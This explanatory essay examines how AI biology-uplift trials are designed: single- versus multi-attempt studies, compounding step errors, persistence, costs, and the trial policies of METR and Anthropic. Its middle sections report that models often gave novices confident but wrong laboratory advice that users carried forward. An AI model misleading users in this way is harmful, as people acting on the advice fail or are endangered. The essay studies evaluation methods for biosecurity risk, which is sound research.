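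A one-attempt study can't show the diagnostician's value, however many people it recruits, because the diagnostician makes no difference on the first attempt. More attempts can also make the other model's effect easier to detect, even though its risk ratio falls. With one attempt each, a trial would need about 680 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 15%. With ten attempts each, it would need about 130 per arm.

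Real learners wouldn't gain exactly five points per failure, and their progress would eventually level off. The example also assumes the diagnoses are right. If the model's advice made each attempt less likely to succeed than the last, an evaluation of a single attempt would also miss the harm.

### The direction of the errors

In a written study, a participant who puts a wrong step in a plan sees nothing go wrong, so she has little reason to ask the model about it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, only 12% of the novices' responses named error detection as the model's most useful form of help, compared with 35% for explaining concepts. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most in the areas they knew least, but one cautioned that this may be because people find it harder to notice errors outside their own field. A physical attempt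 would expose at least some of those errors.

Leaving out failures understates uplift if the model is good at diagnosing them, and overstates it if the model misleads people. The transcripts from the eight-week trial suggest that 2025 models often misled people. This may have changed since, but written studies can't show whether it has.

Short studies also give people little time to learn to use the model, so they would usually understate uplift. This puts only the model arm at a disadvantage, because nearly everyone already knows how to use a search engine. On one set of molecular biology questions in the study of 57 novices, models working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Those novices could have scored much higher by making better use of the models' answers.

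However, practice might not close that gap. OpenAI trained its participants before they started and found no clear link between earlier chatbot experience and accuracy, although its groups were too small to rule one out. Longer use can also make people trust the model less. One RAND team told Mouton and colleagues that it had to check more facts over time, and participants in the eight-week trial lost confidence in their models. Some of that distrust may have been useful if it stopped people from following bad advice, but checking takes time.

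None of these studies reports a retention test, so their results could overstate uplift for someone who might lose access to the model. Learning from the model could also make uplift look too small. Ten of the 57 novices alternated between tasks with and without models over two months. If they learned some biology from the models, they took that knowledge into their next task without one, which would have raised the control scores. The design has the advantage of comparing people with themselves, but it can't separate lasting learning from ordinary differences between tasks.

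Scoring steps separately can also understate uplift, because errors compound over a procedure. Suppose a novice gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 90% of the time. She will complete the whole procedure in 35% of attempts. If a model raises her success rate on every step to 95%, she will complete it in 60%. The risk ratio is about 1.06 for a single step but 1.7 for the whole procedure.

The opposite happens if the model helps with nine steps but gives bad advice on the tenth. Suppose her success rate rises to 95% on each of the nine steps and falls to 50% on the tenth. Her average per step is still slightly higher than without the model (90.5% instead of 90%), but she now completes the procedure in only 32% of attempts. A study that averaged her step scores would report a small gain even though the model had made her worse at the task.

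For novices, overstating uplift is probably the greater concern. Expert testers told Anthropic that Mythos 5 underestimated how failure rates compound in laboratory work. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Novices are more likely to carry them forward.

OpenAI tried to account for compounding by giving no credit for later steps in a section if a participant had missed an early one. This makes sense for a single attempt, since the later steps would be useless. But as Walsh points out, someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. If both could try again, the first person might need to fix only one thing.

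Short studies also can't show who would give up. Volunteers have little reason to quit during a single supervised session, but someone who has been failing for a month might give up. A model could raise the success rate just by keeping people going. Suppose every attempt has a 10% chance of success and a fifth of people give up after each failure. About 36% will eventually succeed. If a model's encouragement halves the share who quit after each failure but doesn't improve anyone's skill, about 53% will succeed.

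A study with one attempt would understate uplift if the model helped people keep trying after failures, and overstate it if the model's confident but wrong advice made them give up sooner. There is no good evidence for either effect, and similar numbers of people in each arm of the eight-week trial kept attending. In the study of 57 novices, participants could stop when they felt they had made no real progress since their last half-hourly answer. Recording how often people in each arm stopped this way would give a rough measure of persistence, but persistence with a written question may not predict persistence after weeks of failed physical work.

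### The case for short studies

The decisive advantage of short studies is that developers can finish them before releasing a model. According to METR, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and planning a release. An eight-week trial would take longer than that, even without the time needed to design it and recruit participants.

Single-session evaluations also take far less of people's time. Participants in the OpenAI study worked for roughly 310 hours in total, while those in the eight-week trial attended for more than 22,000. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, so five hours each for 50 experts would cost $25,000 in wages. Security, recruitment, software and grading add to that, and OpenAI described such studies as expensive.

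Developers can repeat a short task with each new model, as Anthropic did with its virology protocol. The results give some idea of the trend if the conditions stay the same. Anthropic's conditions differed slightly, because participants in the earlier Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of three. Written tasks also avoid most physical hazards, but they can still expose participants to dangerous information. OpenAI limited the size of its study partly for that reason, and gave each of the five tasks a different subject so that nobody would learn a complete process.

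OpenAI intended its study as a "tripwire", an early sign that a model needs more careful testing. A short study suits this purpose, since a large gain on written work is a good reason to run a longer trial. But a null result is less reassuring, because a model that doesn't improve people's first plans might still help them recover from failures.

By 2026, written tests had also become much less useful for ruling out danger. In the study of 57 novices, those with models outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert comparison. METR makes a similar point about benchmarks. Companies once used them to help rule out risks when models scored below experts. Models now score above experts on most of them, and the main uncertainty is whether people can turn the models' help into physical results.

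### Lessons from the $1.9 million trial

The eight-week trial was designed to reduce that uncertainty, but it cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models launched during the trial, and METR describes its result as a snapshot of mid-2025.

METR argues that finding people who can run such trials well, especially on the operational side, is a bigger obstacle than money. It compares the cost of a trial with that of two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). The comparison slightly favors the trial, since researchers can run a benchmark on a new model in hours, while a new trial needs new participants. METR responds that models now beat most benchmarks within months, after which the benchmarks can no longer help rule out a risk.

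METR also says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving participants access to another model is straightforward. That would keep the trial more up to date, but it wouldn't show which model had helped. Comparing models would require a separate group for each one, and the groups in the eight-week trial were already too small to measure moderate effects on the harder tasks.

METR's main proposal is to run detailed trials about twice a year, and more often later, while developers continue to test each new model with benchmarks. The trials would show how well benchmark results predict what people can do. If four models launched every eight weeks, about 13 would appear in six months, so most releases would still depend on the faster benchmark tests. METR suggests that if policymakers needed constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial that recruited new participants as models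 came out.

The twice-yearly schedule depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake after release. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company that controls access to the model can tighten its safeguards. METR accepts a few months of higher risk in that case if misuse is unlikely. The argument fails for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back. METR says it also fails if the possible harm is too great to tolerate between trials.

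Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. This saves effort for more important trials, but if the decision depends on tests that poorly measure how well a model helps people after a failed attempt, the company could skip a trial that would have found a real change. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusions on chemical and biological risk, encourages the company to expand its human-run evaluations and work with third parties on independent risk assessments. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills.

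METR also advises developers to start building safeguards before a trial finds a serious danger. Recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for the results would have to delay its next release or go ahead with safeguards it had barely tested.
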